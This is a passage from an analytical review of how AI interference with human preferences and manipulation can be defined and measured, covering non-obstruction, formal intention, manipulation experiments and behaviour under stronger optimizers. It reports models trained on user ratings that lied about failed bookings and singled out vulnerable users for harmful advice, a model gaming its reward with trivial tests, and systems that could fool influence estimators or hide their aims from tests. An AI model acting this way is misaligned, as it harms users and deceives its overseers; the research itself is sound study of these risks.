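This makes non-obstruction far more favourable to a responsive assistant. Suppose someone who divides their week between cooking and teaching asks for help finding a full-time job as a cook. If they could ever come to prefer teaching, they would then rate the result below inaction, so unambiguous desirability would forbid the help. Non-obstruction would allow it, provided that the assistant would have found a teaching job for someone who wanted one. But if a shopper would end up with blue shoes whatever they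 had wanted at the start, the assistant obstructs nearly every goal the shopper could have had. This is a fair description of manipulation, and it doesn't require judging which shoes are best.

Derek's assistant can pass Turner's test at the start, because it helps Derek if he wants to be a poet and can leave him alone if he wants to be content. It fails if the test is repeated after he has become an unhappy poet and the assistant won't let him stop. Turner wants the AI to pass the test throughout its operation, which brings the test close to Ammann's requirement that people can redirect a change while it is under way.

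Under non-obstruction, designers still have to choose the set of goals. They would presumably leave out torture, and they have to leave out the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, since every AI obstructs it. If the set includes tired Diana's wish to be left alone, the training app fails the condition. The condition also shares the weaknesses of its baseline: if another AI would have killed everyone, an AI that kills them first obstructs nothing. Turner presents the condition as a way of thinking about what people want from AI, not as a test that anyone could run, because it requires knowing how a person would act on goals they don't have.

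In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and their own condition, shutdown instructability. They prove that a system meeting their condition shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user. Shutdown instructability is a variant of corrigibility, which requires an AI to follow an overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. Designers who rely on the overseer's instructions therefore still need to specify which influence is inappropriate.

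## Intended influence and manipulation

Another way to identify inappropriate influence is by its purpose and method instead of its size. A doctor's honest warning may change how a patient lives for decades, while a shopkeeper's false claim that an offer is about to end may cost a customer only a few euros. Judged by size, the doctor interferes more, but most people would object only to the shopkeeper, because he intends to mislead and his method would fail with a customer who knew the facts.

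### Intention as a reason for acting

Applying this idea to machines requires a definition of intention that doesn't depend on what, if anything, a machine experiences. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently if the action had made no difference to that effect.

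Suppose a video app can end an episode with or without a preview of the next one, and earns one point for every hour that it plays. Some viewers have fallen asleep by then, and the app runs on for three hours whatever it shows:

| | Preview | No preview |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer awake (90 percent) | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Viewer asleep (10 percent) | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The app averages 2.1 points with the preview and 1.2 without it, so it shows the preview. If the app were guaranteed the same viewing times without the preview, leaving it out would also earn 2.1 points, and the app would have no reason to show it. By this definition, the app intends to affect viewing time.

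In general, let a be the action the agent chose, a′ an alternative, and Y a set of variables that would take the values Y_a under a. The set passes the test if, for some alternative,

E[U under a] ≤ E[U under a′, with Y held at Y_a].

An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set that passes the test and no smaller subset of that set passes. The test uses sets because some actions have more than one sufficient reason. In one of the paper's examples, a man plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone. He would still plant it if one death were already guaranteed, but not if both were, so he intends both. Requiring that no smaller subset passes excludes irrelevant variables, such as the noise of the explosion.

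A second step identifies which value of the variable the agent intends. Suppose a patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient survived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat the intended outcome as the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks possible. For the video app, that is three hours of viewing, which happens only when viewers fall asleep and which the app can't bring about. The app then doesn't count as intending the second hour of viewing, even though that hour is its only reason for showing the preview.

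Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out this fault with a similar example and correct it by guaranteeing outcomes in no more circumstances than necessary. Here, only viewers who are awake need to be guaranteed two hours. Those who are asleep get three hours anyway, so guaranteeing those hours adds nothing. The app therefore intends the second hour for viewers who are awake and intends nothing for the rest. Ward and colleagues prove that, by their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

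Both definitions still depend on a kind of baseline, because they compare the action with a chosen set of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, a flattering chatbot might intend both to inform and to please its user if the alternative is silence, but only to please if the alternative is the same answer without flattery.

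### Intended effects, side effects and incentives

The preview also leaves viewers tired the next day, which doesn't affect the app's score. The app would still show the preview if viewers were going to be just as tired anyway, so their tiredness is a side effect, even if the app can predict it perfectly. Ward and colleagues give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. Their definition covers only direct intent, while the broader legal notion of indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. A rule against directly intended interference would therefore not stop the app from tiring its viewers, even when it predicts that effect.

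Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for instrumental control incentives also applies to intention. With specific numbers, however, an agent can have such an incentive on a variable without intending to influence it, because the incentive exists even if the agent's effect on the variable lowers the agent's score. In the variant of the two-post example in which agitation reduces clicks, the recommender has an incentive on mood. But if users were going to be agitated anyway, it would still choose the political post, which gets 0.6 clicks to the neutral post's 0.5, so it doesn't intend to agitate them. That seems right, since it would get more clicks if they stayed calm.

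In the original two-post example, the same test strangely implies, under either definition, that the recommender doesn't intend to agitate users. It shows the political post only because agitated users click on it with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3. But if users were going to be agitated whatever it showed, they would still click on the neutral post with probability only 0.5, so the recommender would still choose the political one. Agitation increases clicks only on the political post, so guaranteeing agitation doesn't remove the reason to show that post.

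A modeller can reverse this verdict by adding a variable for the content that the user sees, between the recommender's decision and the click. This doesn't change the recommender's behaviour or the click rates. Guaranteeing political content alone gives the alternative decision 0.3 clicks, and guaranteeing agitation alone gives it 0.5. Guaranteeing both gives it 0.8, so the pair passes the test and agitation counts as intended.

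Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what a person intends depends on the choice of variables in the model. In one example, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person intends to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if a single variable covers both, the person intends to kill him. A company could likewise use separate variables for a user's long evenings with its chatbot and the user's neglect of friends, and conclude that the chatbot intends only the long evenings.

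### Looking for intention in behaviour

Ward and colleagues also propose a test that requires no knowledge of a system's goals. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. The result matches their definition if the system responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests that it intended to get the user medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the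 user to learn how to make the explosive.

A better explanation is that the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to the danger. In a conversation, a tester can usually guarantee an outcome only by telling the model about it, which may also change the model's beliefs or aims.

### Four axes of manipulation

Intention is one of four axes in Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a review of how to define manipulation that no human designer intended. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. The last axis is harm. Each gives the wrong answer in some cases if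 used alone:

| Axis | Counts, but is not manipulation | Manipulation that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A maths program scored on exam results corrects a pupil's mistakes | A chatbot repeats a guilt trip from a novel in its training data and gains nothing by it |
| Intent | The same program plans its exercises to change what the pupil believes | A chatbot trained on approval flatters a user out of habit, even when approval is certain |
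| Covertness | A search engine quietly moves outdated medical pages down its results | A companion chatbot openly tells a user that it will suffer if they leave, and that they will be to blame |
| Harm | Honest career advice leads someone to join a firm that then fails | A health app invents a bad test result, which gets a smoker to quit |

Combining the axes doesn't solve the problem. A definition that required all four would miss every case in the last column. Carroll and colleagues consider dropping intent and requiring the other three, but then a system that stumbled on a covert and harmful tactic once, while trying actions at random, would count as manipulative. They don't settle on a definition, though they think changing incentives and reducing covertness would help under any of these definitions.

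The companion chatbot's open emotional pressure is especially hard to classify, because Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The user in this example doesn't assent, but the paper also describes coercion as leaving the victim only one acceptable option, and this user is still free to leave. The guilt trip is neither persuasion nor coercion in these senses, so manipulation is the natural name for it. Some philosophers do define manipulation partly as a kind of pressure, which need not be hidden.

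### Covertness depends on the person

Another objection is that what is hidden from one person may be obvious to another. An adult may recognise a countdown clock on a shopping site as a sales tactic, while a child believes it. Covertness also depends on social norms. Where people expect to haggle, nobody takes the first price as sincere, but it could mislead a visitor who doesn't know the custom. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard of covertness could be independent of context. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it exists, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance would make its influence covert.

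The best reply is that a property can depend on the person and still be testable, as an allergy is. A tester can tell some people how an influence works, leave others uninformed, and compare the effects. If the influence relies on ignorance, it should be weaker among those who were told. Norms then affect the result through what people already know, so the definition need not include them. The comparison also avoids asking people whether they noticed the influence, a question that may prompt them to say yes.

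Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 participants seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants also saw disclosures that identified the model's tactics and hidden incentives. Those participants' beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective, so most of the influence seems to have depended on people not knowing about the tactics or incentives. But the disclosures revealed both together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Since everyone talked to a manipulative model, it also can't show whether similar warnings would make people distrust an honest adviser.

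Manipulation can also be more or less covert. In pilot interviews with 12 people, an early version of the model often manipulated so blatantly that participants noticed without help. One participant had felt pushed but didn't know how until the interface labeled the tactic.

The test still wouldn't identify the companion chatbot's guilt trip, because the chatbot has already said what it is doing and has nothing left to disclose.

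### Persuasion through reasoning

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning works better for the companion chatbot, whose user stays out of guilt without having found a good reason to stay. This definition could also help with path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive for good influence along with the bad. If designers could exclude only the effects that bypass or weaken reasoning, a tutoring program would still have an incentive to teach.

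The causal graph would need separate nodes for the message, the person's reasoning, other responses such as fear or haste, and the choice. It would have at least three routes:

- **Persuasion:** message → reasoning → choice
- **Bypassing:** message → fear or haste → choice
- **Weakening:** message → fear or haste → reasoning → choice

Like persuasion, the last route passes through reasoning. A false deadline, for example, may leave a customer too hurried to compare offers properly. A rule therefore can't permit every effect that passes through the reasoning node. It would have to distinguish effects on the reasons a person considers from effects on the person's ability to weigh them.

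Experiments on messages don't easily separate these routes. Suppose a chatbot sells flood insurance with true statistics and frightening photographs. Ten percent of customers buy it if they see neither, 25 percent if they see only the statistics, 20 percent if they see only the photographs, and 45 percent if they see both. The statistics alone add 15 percentage points and the photographs alone add 10, but together they add 35, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those extra 10 points might come from customers whose fear made them take the statistics seriously, or from customers whose fear stopped them comparing prices.

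Even the effect of the photographs alone is hard to classify, because they may teach customers what a flood does to a house. Carroll and colleagues give graphic smoking warnings as an example of influence that isn't purely rational but doesn't clearly seem manipulative.

Lies make the reasoning node even harder to specify. Someone who is falsely told that their bank is about to fail may reason perfectly well when they withdraw their savings. The lie works through their reasoning, so a definition based only on the causal route would classify it as persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this by counting misrepresentation as manipulation, but then the node has to include whether the person's premises are true. True premises can also mislead, as in an example from Carroll and colleagues in which someone who wants to keep a person off a plane tells them about real recent crashes.

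To classify that case, a modeller needs a standard for how much weight a few crashes deserve and how much fear is reasonable. The route definition therefore requires a judgment about which reasons are good or bad, which causal definitions were supposed to postpone. There is also no agreed boundary between a person's reasoning, beliefs and preferences, so two modellers could draw it differently and classify the same case differently.

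### An experiment on manipulative instructions

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics separately from their results in the study of 10,101 people described earlier, which included health and finance tasks. In a third task, participants gave their views on a public policy before and after they talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards. In each domain, the researchers randomly split participants into three groups of about equal size. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive or invent facts with the other. The comparison group read cards, which also favoured one side.

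These percentages come from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides include only participants whose first view opposed the goal.

| Domain | Outcome | Manipulative instructions | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| | Signed a petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| | Donated from their bonus | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance | Changed preferred fund | 65 | 62 | 35 |
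| | Asked to see an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| | Staked bonus money | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health | Changed preferred supplement | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| | Paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more people's minds than the cards did. They also led more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses, but the groups did not differ significantly on any other action.

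Comparing the model with the cards measures what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading, so comparing the two versions of the model is a better way to isolate the effect of manipulation. On public policy, 30.3 percent of replies contained manipulative tactics when the instructions called for them, compared with 8.8 percent when they did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome there, so the extra manipulation probably added little. On health, the manipulative version changed more preferences, but participants also rated it as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78), so it may have been more convincing for reasons other than manipulation.

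Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources of information. These correlations don't establish what the tactics caused, since the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting. Researchers would have to assign tactics at random to find out.

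The counts of tactics are also uncertain because another language model did the labelling. It was right on about 95 percent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set. The results also varied by country, with significant differences between Indian participants and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Models trained on users' approval

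A model may also learn to manipulate without being told to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training language models on simulated users' ratings. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In most settings, the same model also simulated the users.

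Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded or talked them out of their trip. In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users would reward such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from clues about their character, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Harm this concentrated could easily stay within a limit on average influence. Standard tests did not detect it either, because the model's scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

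Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Even when safety examples made up to 75 percent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, though they improved the model's test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking.

It is less clear whether the model intended any of this. Its written reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often also showed a willingness to deceive them. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. One could instead test for intent by guaranteeing the model a good rating and seeing whether it stops encouraging drug use. But if the encouragement has become a habit, it may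 continue anyway. A more informative test would then be to guarantee good ratings throughout training and see whether the habit ever forms.

These experiments had no real users. Since then, developers of two chatbots have described related problems with real people's ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, this was one of several changes that together may have made the model more sycophantic. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI withdrew the update. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

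*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, identifies a more specific cause. The chatbot's developers built models to predict which replies would earn a thumbs-up. Users usually gave one at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and often gave none after a clarifying question. A chatbot trained directly on those predictions could therefore raise its score by flattering people, or by giving a long answer instead of asking what they meant. The developers decided to use the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. Both cases support the simulations' general warning about user feedback, but they concern flattery and are not evidence that real chatbots have learned to single out vulnerable users.

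## Which definitions hold against far more capable optimizers

To apply any definition of interference, designers need a model of people, and a system that is much better than they are at steering people may find the places where that model is wrong. This argument from approximation has four premises:

1. Designers must choose a protected variable and, depending on the definition, a causal graph, a baseline or a measure of change.
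2. Each choice only approximates what the designers care about, so the definition permits some policies that do interfere with people.
3. Some of those policies score higher than any harmless policy.
4. A more capable optimizer considers more policies, and more unusual ones.

If all four are true, a more capable optimizer is more likely to choose a policy that passes the designers' test and still interferes with people.

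For example, suppose every policy that earns enough clicks shifts users' preferences by 10 points, and the designers reject any policy with an estimated shift above 6. Their estimator is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Policies the optimizer tries | Lowest estimated shift, on average | Chance that at least one policy passes |
|---|---|---|
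| 10 | 8.5 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | Almost 100% |

The estimator is equally accurate in every row. A wider search finds more of the estimator's rare large errors, and the optimizer keeps a policy that benefits from one. Real errors may be easier to exploit, because they often follow patterns that an optimizer can learn.

Capable optimizers also find strategies that experts don't expect. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues note in their 2025 work on MONA that the move was very good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward is only approximate, a baffling move may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and people can't reliably tell which.

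### Removing the reason to search

The main objection concerns premise 3. A penalty still rewards any influence that the estimator misses, whereas an objective that ignores effects passing through people's preferences gives the optimizer no reason to look for such influence. In the example, a policy chosen without regard to the estimated shift would still move people by 10 points, but the estimator would probably report about 10, so the designers would know. (If they then retrained until some policy passed, they would be running the search themselves, and the numbers in the table would apply again.)

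The best support for this objection comes from MONA, which trains an agent only on immediate reward and an overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, and their proof doesn't depend on anyone detecting bad behaviour. They contrast MONA with "patching", which works only when designers can detect the bad behaviour and change the reward to discourage it.

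In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA prevented the trick without the researchers having to detect it. The experiments used small language models in two-step tasks, along with a simple grid world, and none involved people's preferences.

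The incentive proof does not rule out other kinds of influence. A MONA agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. A weak persuader might need fifty conversations to change someone's mind, while a much stronger one might need a single message. MONA removes the incentive to persuade over many conversations but not the incentive to persuade in one message, so its protection could become less useful as persuasive ability grows. When the researchers let approval depend on the observed results of actions, the agent could again learn to exploit its reward over several steps. They also warn that a trained agent may behave in ways its training did not directly encourage.

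Some evidence suggests that approval can favour the wrong influence even when nobody designs it to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, found that users sometimes gave favourable ratings to exchanges that could weaken their control over their beliefs or decisions. The researchers also wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A standard preference model, used to predict which replies are helpful, honest and harmless, sometimes scored the disempowering answers higher than the available alternatives. An overseer built from such a model could approve of influence that a more far-sighted person would reject.

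The objection therefore defeats premise 3 only when the influence follows the routes in the designers' graph and the rest of the objective doesn't reward similar influence in another way.

### How each definition fares

A ban on all influence doesn't get weaker as optimizers improve, because it excludes policies regardless of their score. But in most of the 2024 examples by Carroll and colleagues, only inaction satisfies it. A more capable system may have even fewer permitted actions, since more of what it does affects people. Carroll and colleagues' alternative, which rules out any policy that a person would object to under any view they could reach, can also become stricter as systems improve. If a system could talk someone into almost anything, it could lead them to object to almost anything. A ban on all influence may still suit an optional feature that is allowed to do nothing. But nobody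 can confirm from data that influence is exactly zero, so designers would have to allow some tolerance, which an optimizer could exploit.

Penalties are more vulnerable because an optimizer can avoid them by causing shifts that the estimator misses. In the 2022 recommender simulations, the learned user model greatly overestimated the performance of the unpenalized recommender but not the penalized one, so the claim that stronger optimizers would exploit such errors is still a conjecture.

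Pressure to reach a goal can also change the kind of influence a system uses. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, tested models with instructions to steer users towards an option, prolong the conversation or increase dependence. These instructions led DeepSeek-V3.2 to use more covert emotional tactics, while GPT-5.4 barely changed. A penalty based only on false statements might miss most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.2.

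Designers can make a penalty more reliable by checking the chosen policy with a second measure not used in training. In the example at the start of this section, an independent estimator would usually put the lucky policy's shift at about 10 again. For a recommender trained on clicks, the second measure could be a survey. The check loses its value if the designers keep rejecting policies until one passes both measures, and it can't help if both measures miss the same thing.

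The proof behind path-specific objectives is about optimal policies, so it fits strong optimizers better than weak ones, but it still depends on the causal graph. A recommender that only orders posts has far fewer routes to its users' opinions than one that also writes posts, answers questions and contacts users' friends, so a graph drawn for the first system would not protect the users of the second.

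A more capable optimizer that searches more options can also have larger side effects on preferences, even if it has no incentive to change them. Suppose a recommender picks the post with the highest path-specific score, and higher-scoring posts tend to be slightly more agitating, with a correlation of 0.3. If scores and agitation both follow bell curves, the best of 10 posts will on average be 0.46 standard deviations more agitating than a typical post. The best of 1,000 will be 0.97 standard deviations more agitating, and the best of a million 1.46. If the correlation were −0.3, the chosen posts would be less agitating by the same amounts.

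Similarly, in the simulated news feed described earlier, accurate recommendations made preferences drift faster. Farquhar and colleagues cite competing pressures as a reason to consider political preferences stable, but those pressures come from people and existing media, so they are weak evidence that preferences would stay stable under a far more persuasive system. The size of a side effect also depends on the system's reach. Changing one vote in 10,000 is negligible on a site with 5,000 readers, but on a site with 100 million it changes 10,000 votes.

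Definitions based on intention count any nudge, however small, that a system makes in order to change someone's mind. The difficulty is finding out the system's reasons. Levine notes that current safety practice relies on reading the text that models produce while reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Tests of behaviour also have problems. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) rewarded language models for better work by offering them outcomes they had seemed to value in choice tests. They conclude that coherent preferences in such tests are not evidence that those preferences drive behaviour elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it. If so, telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may not be an effective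 intervention either. A more capable system might also recognise the test and hide its aims, though this is conjecture.

Excluding side effects also becomes more troubling as prediction improves. A clumsy system causes many harms that it doesn't foresee, but a very capable one might foresee nearly all the harms it causes and still not directly intend them, because they contribute nothing to its score.

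### Small pushes over many interactions

A limit on each interaction may do little to prevent a large change over time. Suppose a chatbot may move a person's preferences by at most 0.01 per interaction, and the person has 10,000 interactions with it, or about 27 a day for a year. If every interaction uses the full allowance, the result depends on the directions of the pushes:

| Directions | Total shift |
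|---|---|
| All the same | 100 |
| 55 percent one way, 45 percent the other | About 10 |
| 51 percent one way, 49 percent the other | About 2, give or take 1 |
| Random | Typically about 1 |

The total of steady pushes grows in proportion to their number, so it reaches 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of their number and reaches 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

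The calculation assumes that the effects last and that preferences can keep moving. On a scale from 0 to 1, a hundred steady pushes would take someone from one end to the other, and preferences could go no further. If 1 percent of the accumulated shift faded at each interaction, the total would level off at about 1 instead of reaching 100.

A slight bias is hard to detect in one person's records. With only 100 interactions, an auditor would struggle to tell the system with 55 percent of its pushes in one direction from the random one, which often produces a split at least that uneven. Pooling many users' records would reveal a bias that is the same for everyone, but pushes in different directions for different people could cancel out in the average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, warns that personalized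 systems might gradually shift preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. That is a conjecture, but given this arithmetic, small individual effects would not be reassuring.

A cumulative budget closes the most obvious gap. If no user may end up more than 1 away from their baseline, steady pushes must stop after 100 interactions. This budget would also flag some harmless systems, because random pushes would leave about a third of users outside it after 10,000 interactions.

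The budget doesn't determine which people the system influences. If the limit of 1 applies to the average across a million users, the system could move 10,000 people by 100 each and leave everyone else alone. Even the small language model trained on simulated ratings learned to single out the 2 percent of users who would reward harmful advice, so this kind of targeting doesn't require a very advanced system.

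Separate budgets for each person would prevent such large individual shifts, but the system could still choose when to influence each person. A shift of 1 might make no difference in an ordinary week but decide how someone votes in another. Suppose a referendum is heading for defeat by 51 percent to 49, and a shift of 1 would change the minds of 2 percent of voters, all of them opponents. By shifting only those voters, a system could reverse the result while moving voters by an average of 0.02. A better predictor is better at finding those voters. If each system has a separate budget, ten apps that each moved the same person by 1 could together move them by 10.

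### When the system supplies the baseline

Measuring a departure from a baseline requires estimating what people would have done otherwise, and a very capable system might produce the best estimate. Suppose users' preferences would have stayed at 0 without the system, and the system moves them to 0.6. If its own forecast puts the baseline at 0.5, its measured influence is 0.1 instead of 0.6. A system penalized for measured influence could therefore gain by forecasting that people would have changed anyway. This breaks the requirement that the baseline not depend on the system's current policy or on the action it is considering.

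Designers could instead train a separate forecaster, score it only on accuracy, and test it on a random group of people who don't use the system. That would check the average forecast well, but not the forecast for any one person. Checking a ten-year forecast would also take ten years.

Disagreements would also be hard to settle. A system far better at prediction than its overseers might forecast that a user was going to change careers anyway. If the overseers reject the forecast, they may penalize the system for a change that would have happened without it. If they accept the forecast, they let the system help set the standard by which they judge it.

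The comparison group becomes less useful as the system spreads. People who never use it still talk to those who do, read news it helped write, and live under policies made with its advice. Suppose it shifts its users' preferences by 1 unit and everyone else's by 0.8. A trial comparing the two groups would measure an influence of 0.2, and that figure would fall if the effect on non-users grew. Comparing whole towns or countries would capture more of the effect, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

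Once hospitals, schools and employers depend on the system, switching it off mainly shows the effects of losing it. Levine describes how competition could produce such dependence, as those who don't delegate decisions to AI lose out to those who do. Designers could use people's preferences from before the system existed as the baseline, but these become less relevant every year. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and argue that the harder it is to define in a setting, the more reason there is to be cautious about influence there.

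### What a capable agent must know about its environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a sufficiently adaptable agent must already have learned a causal model. This suggests that causal definitions could become easier to apply as systems improve, even though critics doubt that designers can learn the causal models these definitions require.

Their theorem concerns an agent's regret, the difference between its expected score and the best possible one. Suppose an agent keeps its regret low under a large set of interventions on its environment, and knows what each one changed. Then, except in finely balanced special cases, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its score. The model is exact if the agent has no regret.

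An agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose a medical agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures only patients with a certain gene, and treatment B cures an unknown share of all patients. An experimenter varies the proportion of patients with the gene and sees the agent switch from B to A when that proportion passes 40 percent. An optimal agent switches when both treatments cure equally many patients, so B must cure 40 percent. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the rest of the model.

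For interference, this could weaken premise 2 of the argument from approximation. Designers could extract the system's own model of its users and use it instead of their rough graph to detect interference. Richens and Everitt suggest that such models could support causal definitions of intent, manipulation and incentives. But they add that an agent with a causal model of its environment can use it to pursue other objectives there. The same model of users would therefore also help a system interfere with them.

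The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its score by changing the environment. This excludes the two-post recommender, which affects clicks partly through mood. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion still holds for agents whose actions change their environment. Extracting the relevant part of the model may be harder. The algorithm in a shorter version of their work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires an optimal agent with a known score and doesn't recover how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. In the two-post example, it wouldn't recover the post's effect on mood, the effect the designers most need to know.

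A related theorem covers agents that pursue goals over several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if such an agent is competent at enough different goals, its policy contains an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. They assume that the agent can observe the environment fully, but an agent can't fully observe a person's preferences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

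None of these theorems yet provides a practical inspection method. As Levine explains, the extraction procedure of Richens and Everitt uses unlimited exact queries, and nobody has proved how many ordinary experiments would be enough. The procedure also requires knowledge of the agent's goal, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. If a system deliberately chose badly during the tests, its regret would no longer be low and the extracted model could be wrong. Even a correct model might contain concepts that don't match anything designers would call a preference, and researchers are still working out when two models' concepts must translate into one another.

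### What behaviour before deployment can reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can learn by watching an agent. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer watches it, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. Even under these assumptions, the observer often can't predict the agent's choice in a new environment.

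In a variant of the two-post example, suppose 10 percent of users stay calm after a political post and 90 percent stay calm after a neutral one. The click rates for each post and mood are the same as in the original example. A tester with complete records asks which post the recommender would show if something kept every user calm.

In the records, 3 percent of users who see the political post both stay calm and click. The 90 percent who became agitated might all click if kept calm, or none of them might. With everyone kept calm, the click rate could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 93 percent for the political post, and from 45 to 55 percent for the neutral one. Either post could be better, so the tester can't rule out either choice by the recommender. To narrow these ranges, the tester would need further assumptions or data from other environments.

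If the observer and the agent know that some part of the environment will change but not how, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any decision. Widespread deployment could come close to this case, since people may respond to a new system in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour even if its environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues prove this for beliefs about whether the agent's decisions are counterfactually fair, which depends on how things would have gone for the same person with a different protected attribute. The same difficulty should arise if the attribute is a user's mood on arrival. Observing a recommender's behaviour would then not show what it predicts an agitated user would have clicked on if they had arrived calm.

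Perceived harm is easier to narrow down. Suppose 70 percent of users would do well under a default decision and 80 percent do well under the system's decision. If the agent's model matches these results, the agent must believe that the system harms between 0 and 20 percent of users, since the other 80 percent do well. Its behaviour alone can't show where in that range its belief lies. If the agent has also adopted a goal with no known relation to the one its designers measure, its behaviour can no longer be used to predict its choices in a new environment.

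These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which relies on the agent's responses to a very large set of interventions. For systems that influence people, that set would include interventions on moods, beliefs and preferences. Researchers can set these freely in a simulation but rarely in real people, so most tests before deployment will leave some of the gaps that Bellot and colleagues describe.

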